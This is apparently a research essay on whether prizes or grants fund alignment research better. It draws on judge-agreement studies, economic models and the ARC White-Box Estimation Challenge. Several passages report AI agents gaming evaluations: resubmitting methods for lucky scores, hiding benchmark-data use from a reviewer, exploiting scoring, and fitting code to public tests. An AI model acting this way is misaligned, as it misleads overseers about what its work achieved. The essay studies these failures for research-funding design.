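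Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science. In replies to critics of the same essay, Carlsmith compares this research to biology, physics and computer science, where human evaluation has a decent record. Conceptual research is harder to check, but in a talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith suggests that progress on the checkable work could help with it. That is an argument for funding better tests and better tools for understanding models early.

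The weakness in this argument is that a whole science may take decades to build a good record, through many replications and failed theories, while a prize jury might have only a month. To know whether such a jury would judge correctly, a funder needs evidence about how often safety researchers agree when they assess the same work.

### How often safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tests whether AI models can pick the safety research proposals that experienced researchers prefer. Building the test first required finding out how often researchers agree with each other.

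Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher then discussed disagreements with one partner and revised the scores. This allowed Baig and colleagues to compare one researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

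Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. The discussions helped only where a researcher reported strong confidence afterwards. Agreement with those judgements was 68%, but they made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

The published test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77% of them right. An answer is right if it matches the preference of one particular researcher who was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Many pairs combined proposals written for different questions, so often no independent researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the opposing pair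 and checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, the result matched the confident researcher's preference in 77% of 85 pairs.

Baig and colleagues think 77% slightly understates real agreement, because people use a five-point scale differently. But it is probably too optimistic for someone planning a prize, because they chose pairs in which one proposal seemed clearly better to somebody, whereas contest judges have to choose between the top two entries even if they are close.

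There are also reasons to expect a real jury to do better. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. One model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues filtered them for quality, so the proposals may have been more alike than entries in an open contest. The researchers were also judging plans, while a prize jury would normally see results.

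In 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of those. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and finished experiments might settle these. In 21%, the researchers put different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. A funder could reduce disagreements of this last kind by stating the weights in the rules, but it would then be imposing its own view of what matters.

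Counting citations would cost less than using a jury, but it doesn't look like a good substitute. Mahajan and colleagues (2025) used how quickly a paper collects citations to measure good research choices in *TastyBench*, and came to suspect that the measure was flawed.

AI judges would also be cheaper, and Delaney's case for paying later rests partly on their improving. But none of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested on TASTE clearly beat guessing. They scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 highest, and guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, so AI judges may get better, but it was the only model that gained from extra reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when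 scoring them one at a time.

A low score only means that a model's answers differ from those of the chosen researchers, who could be wrong. But a funder can't use that possibility as a reason to trust the model, since there is no independent record of which proposals turned out well.

### What AI agents can do with a score

AI models do much better when they have a number to improve. The clearest example in alignment is an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They picked ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, and had AI agents try to reduce them in small open models.

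Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and train the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, but they could see and build on each other's methods and scores. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

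The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. For each benchmark,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. By this measure, the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), 82% for deception and only 26% for sycophancy.

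The gains seem to extend beyond the benchmarks used to score the methods. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results.

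Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is. With feedback and a few weeks, the researchers might well have done much better. But they would also have cost far more, at $150 an hour compared with about $4 for an agent. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200.

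Such agents could make a prize for a scorable goal less worthwhile. Suppose a foundation offers $100,000 for the training method that most reduces deception on a held-out test. Many entrants would probably use similar agents, which the foundation could have run itself for a few thousand dollars. Entrants would still add some extra search through different agent set-ups, their own computing power and occasionally an idea that no agent would have tried. That could be worth $100,000 for large models, where each attempt is expensive, but it doesn't seem worth that much for small ones.

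As a precaution, the funder could run agents on the problem before announcing the prize, publish their best score, and pay only for entries that beat it by a clear margin. If the agents do well enough, the funder doesn't need the prize.

The funder might also get more from paying for the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. When they gave agents a single benchmark to improve, the resulting methods did not generalise, so each alignment failure needs several good tests that measure it in different ways. The tests also have to withstand cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others used benchmark data and hid this from the automated reviewer. Cheating may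 be more common in an open contest, where entrants would have money at stake and nobody would be watching their agents.

It is less clear how far these results extend beyond failures that are already easy to measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem and a score. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the level of the best human expert with less than half the experimental computing, though the margin is uncertain (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth as much per run. So current models can design and interpret experiments very well once somebody has chosen the problem and the score. On TASTE, which tests the choice between research plans, the models barely beat chance. If that difference persists, funders will need to spend less on finding people who can reach a measurable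 target and more on people who can tell which targets are worth reaching.

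## How accurate the judging must be before a prize is worth offering

A team that wants a prize can do the research, or it can submit something that only looks like research and hope the judges make a mistake. The prize therefore has to cover the cost of honest work and also make that work pay better than a worthless entry. The prize has to be larger when the judging is less accurate.

### The smallest prize that works

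Suppose the research costs a team c and succeeds with probability p. The judge pays for a real success with probability t and for a failure with probability f. If the prize is V and the funder pays every entry that passes, a team that does the work expects to gain

[pt + (1 − p)f]V − c.

A team that spends nothing and submits a worthless entry expects fV. Effort pays only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

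p(t − f)V ≥ c.

The smallest workable prize is therefore

V = c / [p(t − f)].

For a project that costs $200,000 and has a one in five chance of success, the prize has to be $1 million if the judge is perfect (t = 1, f = 0). If t = 0.77 and f = 0.23, the prize has to be about $1.85 million, and a worthless entry would then win about $426,000 on average.

These error rates are only illustrative. The 0.77 comes from Baig and colleagues' estimate of how often safety researchers would agree about selected pairs of proposals, which may differ from how often judges would assess finished research correctly. The 0.23 is based on the assumption that judges mistake failures for successes as often as they mistake successes for failures. If t and f are equal, perhaps because the judges reward good writing and failed projects are as well written as successful ones, no prize is large enough.

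With a $1.85 million prize, an entrant whose work fails still receives $426,000 on average, and a real success raises that average by $1 million. Judging errors have turned part of the prize into a grant for anyone who enters, without the selection that a grantmaker would normally do.

Suppose 100 entries arrive. Ten come from teams that did the work, two of which succeeded, and the other 90 are worthless. On average, the judge passes 1.5 of the successes and 22.5 of the failures, so only about 6% of the passing entries are successes. The funder pays out $44.6 million, which could have funded 223 grants of $200,000. If just ten of the grant recipients had done the work with the same chance of success, the funder would have got the same two successes on average.

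There may be more than ninety worthless entries, since an AI model can write a plausible paper for very little money and each worthless entry would win $426,000 on average. With 1,000 entries and only two real successes, less than 1% of the entries that passed judging would be real successes.

Paying only one winner would not save the funder money if it still wanted honest teams to enter. If it chose the winner at random from the 24 passing entries, each would earn about $77,000 on average, much less than the research cost. Honest teams would stay away unless the single prize rose to roughly $45 million.

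### Better tests, second reviews and entry fees

The table shows how different kinds of judging change the result. Every case assumes two real successes among 100 entries and excludes the cost of the reviews.

| Judging | t | f | Smallest prize | A worthless entry expects | Passing entries that are real | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 0 | $1 million | $0 | 100% | $2 million |
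| One panel | 0.77 | 0.23 | $1.85 million | $426,000 | 6% | $44.6 million |
| Panel that rarely refuses a success | 0.99 | 0.23 | $1.32 million | $303,000 | 8% | $32.3 million |
| Panel that rarely passes a failure | 0.77 | 0.01 | $1.32 million | $13,000 | 61% | $3.3 million |
| Two panels that must both approve | 0.59 | 0.05 | $1.85 million | $98,000 | 19% | $11.8 million |

Refusing fewer successes and passing fewer failures reduce the smallest prize equally, but they affect the payout very differently because failures greatly outnumber successes. If t stays at 0.77, f has to be below about 1.6% before most passing entries are real successes. Proof-checking software can probably achieve that, but I would not expect it of a panel of experts reading conceptual work. A funder improving a test should therefore usually start by reducing the share of failures that pass.

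Reviewing entries also costs money. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, spending 20 hours on each of 100 entries would cost $300,000. Reviewing 1,000 entries would cost $3 million, more than the prize.

A second review of only the entries that pass the first is much cheaper. Sending those 24 entries to another panel would add about $72,000 and reduce the payout by almost $33 million. The smallest prize stays the same, because 0.77² − 0.23² is also 0.54. But the two panels together would reject about 41% of the real successes.

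This calculation assumes that the panels err independently. Two panels of alignment researchers with similar training could easily overlook the same flaw, so the second stage should preferably be a different kind of check, such as repeating the experiment. Even at the full $200,000 per project, repeating 24 entries would cost $4.8 million.

An entry fee deters a worthless entry only if it exceeds the entry's expected winnings. With one panel, the fee would have to be $426,000. An honest team would then just break even on average, as it would with a perfect judge and a $1 million prize, but it would have to put up $626,000 for a one in three chance of being paid. With the panel that rarely passes a failure, a fee of about $13,000 would be enough. Fees therefore work best when the judging is already good. Rietzke (2015), in *Push or Pull?*, adds that large entry fees are uncommon and may be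 impossible for researchers who are short of cash.

The funder also has to limit repeat entries. If a worthless entry has a 23% chance of passing and the errors are independent, someone who submits five has a 73% chance of getting at least one through. In two thirds of the cheating that Chen and colleagues found among their AI agents, the agent similarly repeated a run in the hope of a lucky result.

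### Paying for the part that shows up in the score

We have assumed so far that the judge tries to measure the right thing and sometimes gets it wrong. A judge can also measure one part of the job very accurately and miss the rest.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers paid according to test scores, who will probably spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A more accurate test doesn't solve this, because the problem comes from strongly rewarding one part of the job.

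In the simplest version of their model, the measured result contains no random error and the worker divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured task. The best rate of pay for the measured task is

B₁ − dB₂.

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The term d is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

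Suppose an extra hour spent raising a safety benchmark score is worth $100 to a funder, and an hour spent looking for failures outside the benchmark is worth $300. If each extra hour on the score takes half an hour from the other work, the net value is $100 − $150, or −$50. The funder should pay nothing for the score, even though it measures something useful.

If working on the benchmark makes the unmeasured work easier, d is negative and the funder should pay more for the score than its direct value. This might be true of a benchmark that teams can improve on only by understanding why models deceive, but not of one they can beat by training a model to recognise the style of the questions.

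In the experiments with AI agents, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, so all ten methods passed, but chance alone would probably not have lowered every score.

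An earlier experiment tested how well a weak model could train a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents beat the human researchers on this score, though some exploited the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder reported that the gains then disappeared in production.

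Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that fixed pay can be best even if the worker doesn't mind risk. That result requires three conditions: the unmeasured task is essential, effort can move freely between the tasks, and the worker will do some work without a bonus. The last condition seems plausible for researchers who already care about alignment, but much less so for strangers who enter a contest only for the money, since a fixed payment would give them no reason to work.

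Their other remedy is to give the two kinds of task to different people and offer strong incentives only to those whose results the employer can measure. A funder could offer a prize for improving a benchmark score and pay someone else a salary to look for failures that the benchmark misses. This wouldn't work if only someone who is also looking for those failures can improve the score safely.

### When effort and ability are both hidden

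*Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2019) shows that a grant can be the best choice when a funder knows neither how hard researchers work nor how able they are, even though a prize seems the obvious choice when effort is hidden.

The model has one researcher, who knows her ability and chooses how much effort to make. The funder can't see either, but it can verify how much she invests in things such as equipment. Her chance of success is her ability multiplied by her effort and by a factor that rises with the investment. Even without a prize, she gains something from success, such as profit or personal satisfaction. Both sides care only about average payoffs, and the funder can verify success at no cost.

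If only researchers' effort is hidden, the funder should offer a prize equal to the full value of the result and charge an entry fee. If only their ability is hidden, it should use a grant, which is worth the same to an average researcher as to an excellent one. A prize large enough to attract the average researcher is worth more to the excellent one, because she is more likely to win it, so the funder would overpay her.

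When both are hidden, the funder has to balance the two problems. The most able researchers should always get a prize, but a range of less able ones may get only a grant. The grant still encourages effort, because better equipment makes each hour of work more productive and the researcher already has some reason to want success. Without that reason, a grant would not increase effort.

In one of Rietzke and Chen's examples, success is worth four times as much to the funder as to the researcher, and ability is spread evenly between two thirds and one. If a 10% larger reward increases effort by only about 0.3%, the least able 70% of researchers get a grant and no prize under their formula. That share grows if researchers care more about success for its own sake. This favours grants in alignment research, where many people chose the field because they worry about AI.

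The best grant in this model covers only part of the costs, which stops researchers from exaggerating their ability in order to get a larger one. There is some evidence that willingness to share costs helps predict success. Rietzke and Chen cite a study of small-business grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in which recipients who added their own money were significantly more likely to bring their invention to market. But the US National Science Foundation restricted cost sharing after concerns that it favoured institutions with more money. In alignment research, it could favour AI companies, which could easily pay half the cost of a project when independent researchers often couldn't.

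Other assumptions fit some kinds of alignment research better than others. A funder can verify an investment in computing power, and that investment makes a researcher's time more productive. But a theorist may need little besides time, so a grant tied to equipment would affect her effort much less.

The least realistic assumption is that success is free to verify. If the error rates are known, the funder could in principle correct for them by offering a larger prize and charging a higher entry fee, as in the $426,000 example, but only if researchers can pay the fee and don't mind the risk. Poor judging weakens the case for grants less, because a funder paying for verified investment doesn't have to decide whether the research succeeded.

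Ridley, Sun and Xu (2025), in *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health*, extend this kind of model by letting the funder pay firms whose drugs fail. They find that such payments would be the best way to fund tuberculosis drugs if testing costs less than $1 billion. Firms still try to succeed because a working drug earns them more than the payment for failing, and a regulator decides whether the drug works. Most alignment research has no market to reward success or regulator to verify it, so a researcher paid for failing might have little reason to try to succeed.

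### When to add push funding to a prize

Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft, leave hidden effort out and study which teams decide to take part. Each team privately knows its costs and its chance of success. The funder gives every participant an up-front payment R and every successful team a reward x. A team with cost c and probability of success p takes part if

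R + px ≥ c.

The funder wants to reach a chosen probability of at least one success at the lowest expected cost. Sayed and Snyder find that the funder should almost always use some pull funding. An up-front payment attracts teams with low costs whether or not they are likely to succeed, while a reward for success is worth most to the teams most likely to succeed.

For example, suppose half the teams have a 10% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, and a funder using only up-front payments decides to spend slightly more. With perfect judging, the formulas imply that spending the extra money on rewards adds about 44% more expected successes than increasing the up-front payments. If the judge pays for 77% of successes and 23% of failures (t = 0.77 and f = 0.23), the advantage falls to about 18%. Pull funding keeps some advantage as long as the judge is more likely to pay for a success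 than a failure.

Whether to add push funding depends on how costs vary between teams. A larger reward raises the highest cost a team is willing to bear, and raises it most for the teams likeliest to succeed. If few additional teams have costs that high, most of the extra money goes to teams that would have taken part anyway, and an up-front payment is a cheaper way to attract more. If costs are spread evenly up to some maximum, pull funding alone is cheapest, provided the reward is smaller than that maximum. (The theorem as printed has this last condition the wrong way round, but the proof requires it.)

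If the funder can use only one kind of funding, pull is cheaper when there are many possible teams or a modest chance of success is enough, while push is cheaper when there are few teams or the funder wants a chance of success close to the highest those teams can achieve. Even a very large reward won't attract a team that thinks it has almost no chance, but an up-front payment that covers its costs will. Some parts of alignment research have only a handful of capable teams, which would favour push.

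But Sayed and Snyder assume that the funder can specify the innovation in advance, that teams can finance their own work, and that everyone who takes the money does the research. They note that a shortage of cash would favour push, while misuse of the money would favour pull. Assuming that nobody misuses the money is particularly unrealistic for an open offer in alignment research, because people with no intention of doing the work would take the up-front payment too. The model also leaves out whatever a real grantmaker knows about applicants when choosing whom to fund.

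## Contests scored by an automatic measure

If software can score the entries, organisers can rank thousands of them cheaply. But they still have to turn the research goal into a number, set a computing budget, hide the test cases, limit submissions, check the winners and get their methods published.

The White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026 is a good example from alignment research. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, ran it with the contest platform AIcrowd and offered more than $150,000 in prizes.

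### Turning the goal into a number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to know how likely an AI system is to do something catastrophic. Running the system on many inputs and counting the failures can miss rare ones, and ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* adds that a highly intelligent system may not fall for situations designed to tempt it. ARC would rather predict a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gave this work the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

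*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how such estimates might eventually make an AI system safer. Researchers would look for new structure in the model as it trains, use that structure to improve an estimate of the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

The contest covers only an early part of this plan. Entrants write a program that takes the weights of a small neural network and predicts the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

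One way to estimate the averages is to run the network on N random inputs. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes about a hundred times as many runs.

The other way is to calculate them. This is easy in the first layer, where each neuron's total follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that anyone can work out from the weights. Its average output is exactly

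σ / √(2π),

or about 0.56 for a typical neuron in these networks. In the second layer, the incoming values are no longer normally distributed and they depend on each other, so the calculation becomes an approximation whose errors build up from layer to layer. ARC's own method keeps track of averages, correlations and more complicated statistics as it goes. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports that it beats sampling on wide networks, but it breaks down as networks get deeper.

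AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* gives the score for each network as

mean squared error × max(0.1, computing used / budget),

and a lower score is better. For example, an entry with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that uses half its budget scores 1 × 10⁻⁷. The budget was enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, while the organisers used about a billion runs to get the reference answers. Someone who simply sampled would score about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ however much of the budget they used (above the 10% floor), because half as many runs would double the error and halve the cost.

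### Why ARC started with random networks

The contest used untrained networks, whose weights the organisers drew at random.

ARC considers methods for trained networks very hard to design, even when the networks are tiny, so it hopes to solve the random case first and then work out how to adapt the solution after each step of training. Hilton compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case, and expects the inductive step to be much more difficult. The idea is that a trained network still contains the disorder it started with, so a method that can't handle that disorder alone is unlikely to work once training has added structure.

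Random networks are also convenient for a contest because organisers can generate as many new test cases as they like, and entrants can't exploit regularities that training produced. In a contest on trained networks, entrants could use huge amounts of computing beforehand to fit a predictor to networks of the same kind, and win without learning anything general.

But the contest uses random networks, the largest of which have 16.8 million parameters and no goals, knowledge or ability to deceive anyone. To help with safety, a winning method would also need to work on trained networks, on the more complicated designs used in language models, and on an output such as "this action is catastrophic". If ARC's inductive step is impossible, even a perfect solution to the contest would do little for safety.

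### The computing budget and its loopholes

Without a limit on computation, whoever bought the most computing power would win. AIcrowd measured arithmetic operations instead of time, so faster hardware gave no advantage, and provided a software library to count them. After a warm-up round on 8-layer networks, the organisers changed the task and the rules (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026; AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

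| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 256 neurons wide, 32 layers | 1,024 neurons wide, 16 layers |
| Operations allowed per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Computing outside the official library | Allowed, at a penalty | Banned |
| Submissions per team per day | 50 | 10 |
| Top three prizes for score | $25,000, $10,000, $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000, $10,000 |
| Prize for best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |

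ARC warned everyone at the start that people could hack the counter, for instance by changing the counts held in memory, and that doing so would break the rules. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026), a security engineer who entered the contest, reports that one entrant found that the library counted only half the arithmetic in a certain operation, which roughly doubled the budget. The entrant reported the bug and did not choose the affected entry, which had reached eleventh place, as a final submission. The census also describes two other entries with scores too low for any published technique to explain, one of them nearly 200 times better than the eventual public leader's. The organisers removed both when they rescored the leaderboard.

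Phase 2's ban on outside code closed off many of these routes, but it also required honest entrants to rewrite many ordinary Phase 1 programs before they were eligible. A funder could avoid some of these problems by paying people to attack the scoring system during a warm-up round, before any prize depends on it.

### Hidden tests and limited attempts

A team that can submit 50 times a day for six weeks gets more than 2,000 chances at a lucky score. In his plain-language account of the contest, jamesrahenry says some entrants used hundreds of submissions to learn the quirks of the 50 public test networks. Those networks were also unusually easy, and a random draw would produce a set that easy about one time in 500.

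To prepare for this, the organisers ran each entry on 100 networks and showed entrants the scores for only half of them. To decide the prizes, they run one chosen entry per team on new networks. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* adds that the organisers will generate more networks if the top entries are too close to separate, which would be difficult in a contest with only a few dozen suitable models.

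Other contests set similar limits at different levels. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, let teams in a lie-detection contest submit every 30 minutes, but blocked internet access and capped running time at 30 minutes per 400-row dataset. Frequent feedback helps people improve quickly and does little harm if the final test is new.

### What the entrants found

ARC strongly expected that the best algorithms would not use sampling, but the leading documented methods on the public Phase 1 leaderboard were mostly clever forms of sampling.

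Many entrants replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread as evenly as possible. One entrant proved that no other fixed set of that size, with non-negative weights, could beat it by more than about 0.02% on an idealised version of the task. Others sampled only the neurons whose behaviour was uncertain, or used a calculation to correct the sampled answer. Team Puffi combined several of these ideas and scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling.

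Methods based purely on calculation did worse. One entrant tested how well they could do by replacing parts of an estimator with the true values, which are easy to obtain for the organisers' kind of random network. Even a method that tracked every average and correlation perfectly would have finished only about fifth. This finding won no points, but it is useful to ARC because it shows that better approximations of those two statistics aren't enough on networks of this shape.

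After the rescore, the public leader scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, around 35 times better than plain sampling, using an unpublished method. The public results are provisional because the private run decides the prizes. Phase 1 results from that run were still pending in mid-August, and the winners were due on 15 November.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, explicitly to help ARC's preferred kind of method compete. An early Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), used a weighted average of 75% calculation and 25% sampling, and improved on its baseline by about a quarter.

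### Checking the winners and publishing their methods

In Phase 2, software checks every submission for banned code, AI agents may examine anything suspicious, and a person reviews any unresolved cases. A submission can appear on the leaderboard before its review is finished, so even a highly ranked entry may not have passed review.

Winners must then release their code under an open-source licence, and a team that refuses loses its prize to the next eligible team, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, entrants predict whether AI systems will answer test questions correctly. The competition similarly requires the top ten teams to publish, and offers them workshop presentations and authorship of a paper.

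These rules only cover teams near the top. Other teams have a reason to keep their methods private during the contest, since a published trick helps their rivals. One entrant found that 864 of 1,405 graded entries beat his own, and almost all of those 864 were undocumented. ARC's contest also offered community prizes, typically of $500 to $5,000, for contributions such as useful datasets and write-ups. About twenty participants published their findings, and one released data on 500,000 networks that several others used. Small prizes like these look like good value, because the funder learns about the failed ideas as well as the winning one.

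### A separate prize for understanding

A score can improve without anybody learning much. Two Phase 1 entrants found that multiplying a standard calculation's answer by roughly 0.992 cut its error to about a third, but nobody could derive that multiplier. Another entrant built a program around an elaborate learned component, then discovered that the component used 61% of the computation and had almost no effect on the answer.

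This is probably the best argument for the contest's algorithmic contribution prize, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards at its own discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say it wants the method that most improves its understanding of how to make estimates from weights. It is less interested in entries that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance tricks or opaque code that a language model has optimised. Machine-written code is welcome if people can work out what it does. Entrants must disclose how they used AI and label any explanation they haven't checked, and ARC may skip a write-up that makes dubious claims with too much confidence.

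The score still matters for this prize, because ARC planned to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, perhaps the top ten, and look for new ideas that made a measurable difference. Using the score this way saves a lot of reading and makes it harder to win with an elegant theory that doesn't work.

It could also miss the most relevant work. Besides its hybrid, Team Puffi submitted a method that used no sampling and cut the error of ARC's standard approach by 77% at 32 layers. This was the kind of progress ARC was asking for, but the entry scored about two and a half times worse than plain sampling. A better filter for this prize might judge entries by how much they improve on the best earlier method of the same kind, and reserve a few places for entries that other participants nominate.

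### Contests on trained models

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge (2026) uses models that are much closer to real systems. People entered these models in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual contest for AI systems that solve difficult maths problems. Entrants in the interpretability contest submit a program that has to determine whether a model answers a given problem robustly or by relying on a spurious pattern, according to Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*.

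The organisers find suitable models by changing the problems and seeing how the answers change. They call a model robust if it passes all their checks, and spurious if they confirm that it depends on at least one misleading pattern. They then rank programs by their accuracy on a hidden test set. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters have a separate track, because some interpretability techniques take too much computing power to use on larger ones.

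Nobody planted the flaws, so success would be better evidence about ordinary training than success on random networks. But the labels are less certain than ARC's reference answers, which contain only a tiny, measurable sampling error. A model that passes every robustness check may still rely on a pattern the organisers never tested, and the score would then penalise a program that correctly detected it.

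The contest also shows how a funder can combine push and pull. Researchers could request access to a cluster of up to 128 high-end GPUs with a one-page proposal, then compete on results. This opens the contest to people with a good idea who can't afford to run the models, but somebody has to judge the proposals.

In an older contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023, entrants looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could measure this automatically by running each task on models of increasing size, but reviewers also judged whether the task was important. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each, but nobody won a second prize or the top prize of $100,000.

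Withholding the top prize protected the funder from overpaying, and the smaller prizes still gave entrants some return. But when Jason Wei and colleagues tested the eleven winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing, performance still got steadily worse with size on only four. The original measurements may have been accurate, but they did not predict what the next generation of models would do, which is usually what a safety funder wants to know.

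### Machine-written entries

AI agents have made scored contests much easier to enter and harder to run. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes both effects in an eight-week contest in ordinary machine learning. Entrants had to build the best language model they could within 16 megabytes, including the code, and train it in ten minutes on eight GPUs. More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents.

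The short training time made results easy to repeat, and OpenAI reproduced every entry on its main leaderboard. Reading the code was harder because hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, too many for people to inspect, so OpenAI built an AI reviewer that flagged entries for a human to check.

Agents also copied each other's mistakes. When an entry broke the rules and got an excellent score, other agents sometimes built on the idea, which produced a series of invalid entries. Removing them quickly is therefore more important than it used to be, because honest participants may otherwise waste weeks improving something that can't win.

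Credit also became hard to assign, because many submissions were small changes to the leading entry. OpenAI praises one entry for combining improvements from two earlier submissions and "likely" a third, which suggests that even the organisers could not fully trace the ideas. This matters little when the reward is recognition, but with $100,000 at stake, someone could take the prize by making a minor change to someone else's work on the last day. A funder could pay for each verified improvement when it first appears, or keep code private until the deadline, though people would then share less.

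ARC encouraged AI use and treated the contest partly as an experiment in what agents could do with a well-defined problem. One entrant who wrote an 82-page Phase 1 report had not edited any code by hand. Agents sometimes cheated. In one case, an entrant noticed a suspicious improvement and asked a second model to check the first one's work. The check showed that the first model had fitted the program to the public test cases.

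### Does the score reward the wrong thing?

The most serious objection to ARC's contest is that it paid for good sampling when ARC wanted an alternative to sampling. This looks like the multitask problem, in which people neglect whatever the score leaves out.

Before the contest began, ARC defended allowing every kind of method on the grounds that people should ultimately use whatever performs best. If sampling gives more accurate answers with the same amount of compute, banning it would only hide the weakness of the alternatives.

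This is convincing if the funder cares about the quantity being scored, but much less so for rare disasters. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in ten million. A test with 65,000 random inputs would have a 99% chance of finding no failures. It would then estimate the failure rate as zero, with a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁴. But if people used the model a billion times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. Sampling can win easily at estimating averages and still be nearly useless for the question that led ARC to hold the contest.

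Could ARC have written a score that only the right kind of method would satisfy? It tried something similar in its own research. ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" method, so its researchers looked for a measurable property that could stand in for one. They considered the total squared error as the sampling budget grows. For random sampling, this total is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

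which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic method could always keep the total finite, which would have given AI systems a purely formal target to search for.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a central version of the conjecture, so the main conjecture is very likely false. Another problem is that some sampling methods with evenly spaced inputs satisfy the property even though they aren't mechanistic. ARC still finds it a helpful target for AI systems in some cases, but no longer prioritizes this line of research.

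The work had taken about a person-year, and ARC now considers it a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a formal problem. ARC has moved effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

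## Hiding a known flaw in a model so that entries can be judged

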